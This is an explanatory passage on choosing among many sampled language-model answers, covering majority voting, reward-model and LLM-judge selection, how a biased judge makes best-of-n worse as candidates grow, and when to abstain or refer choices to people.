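A better judge can improve the final choice, and so can more candidates. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, at least one of k independent attempts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this probability is 63% with 100 attempts and almost 100% with 1,000.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that a selector may be able to use little of this. They had Llama 3 8B generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They selected answers by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, or by a vote weighted by those scores.

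| Candidates per problem | At least one correct | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Generating a hundred times as many candidates improved selection by less than one percentage point. Only the final answer counted, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, so a better selector could have used the reasoning to identify correct answers.

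Extra attempts are much more useful when a program can check the candidates. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. However, the tests for 11.3% of the issues could give different results for the same code.

The accuracy of voting levels off because, with enough samples, the most common answer is the one the model is most likely to give. If the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, more samples only make voting more likely to select the wrong one. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both plain and weighted voting approaches a fixed limit, which is higher for weighted voting if the reward model gives correct solutions higher rewards on average.

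Reward model experiments had shown in 2022 that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, instead of levelling off. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a mathematical model of when this happens. Each candidate is a number y drawn from a normal distribution. The right answer is μ, and the error is (y − μ)². The judge gives each candidate a reward of −(y − ν)², where ν is the answer it rewards most. If ν = μ, the error of best-of-n eventually falls in proportion to 1/n². If ν is too far from μ, adding candidates reduces the error at first and then increases it.

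In an extreme case, ν is so high that the judge always picks the largest number. Suppose the candidates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right answer is 1. For example, y could be the length of a summary, where the model tends to write too little and the judge always picks the longest one.

| Candidates | Average error of the selected one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
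| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.46 |

The judge's bias helps up to a point because it moves the selection in the right direction. With 100 candidates, the selected one goes so far in that direction that it is worse than a single random candidate would have been.

Halder and Pehlevan also consider a softer rule that chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(reward/T). A very small T gives best-of-n, and a very large T gives a random choice. For an imperfect judge, the best T can lie in between, and it should be lower when the judge is better. In slides for a 2026 conference, they explain more generally that selection helps if higher rewards go with smaller errors. Sharper selection can do harm if errors are also larger among candidates with unusually high or low rewards.

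The predictions were tested on grade-school math problems, with Llama 3 8B generating the answers and Mistral 7B judging them. There was a best number of candidates and a best T, and a more detailed judging prompt lowered the best T. The results match the predictions only qualitatively, since the model that made them can't predict either value for a new judge.

With a much better judge, trained to check each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost without interruption as the number of candidates, n, grew, but far more slowly than 1/n². For Llama 3 8B, the error was roughly proportional to n^(−0.187), so ten times as many candidates cut it by about 35%. A developer would have to test several pool sizes on problems with known answers to find the right number.

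### Leaving the choice open

A selector can treat two candidates as tied when their scores are too close, then return a default output or refer the choice to a person. Tie calibration applies a similar threshold when researchers test metrics.

The default response, returned when a judge abstains, should be better than a random candidate, or abstaining gains nothing. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, choosing by its mean scores still gave the right response 72% of the time, so choosing at random in those cases would lose useful information. A greedy response is a stronger default. In JETTS, the benchmark of ten judges, four judges did worse than always returning the greedy response. Such a judge might do less damage if it replaced that response only when it strongly preferred another.

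Disagreement between verdicts is a natural signal for abstaining. Yagubyan suggests marking a question as uncertain when more than 20% of repeated verdicts differ from the most common one, as happened for 28% of the questions in that study. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the others. A stricter rule that accepted only unanimous verdicts would raise the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 90.9% but leave about two thirds of the items undecided. It would also accept the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong, a share that would be about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

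A more systematic method sets the threshold from labelled examples. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combines many judges' verdicts into a probability for each of two responses. For every labelled pair, Li computes one minus the probability of the right response, then sets q so that about 90% of the results are at or below it. For a new pair, the method keeps every response whose probability is at least 1 − q.

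Suppose q is 0.6. If the two responses have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the values are 0.45 and 0.55, so the method keeps both and the selector abstains. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the method keeps only the first.

This guarantees that the right response is among those kept for at least 90% of new pairs, on average, provided that they resemble the labelled ones. Accuracy can be lower than 90% on the pairs where the method keeps only one response. If it keeps both responses for half of the pairs, it can't be wrong on those, so all the permitted errors may fall on the other half, where up to 20% of the choices could be wrong.

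Li also argues for keeping weak judges when estimating confidence. Their disagreement can mark a difficult pair, and labelled examples can be used to correct a judge's predictable errors. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 reward models gave a *log loss* (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right response) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Both figures imply a typical probability of about 99% for the right response. This is surprisingly high for a benchmark designed to be hard, so the result needs confirmation on other data.

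Asking a person is worthwhile only if the expected loss from a wrong choice exceeds the cost of human review. If the judge is right with probability p and the candidates differ in quality by D, that loss is (1 − p) × D. D can be large even when the scores are nearly equal, so a selector that sends cases to people should consider both how close the scores are and whether the candidates contradict each other, for example on a date or a dose.
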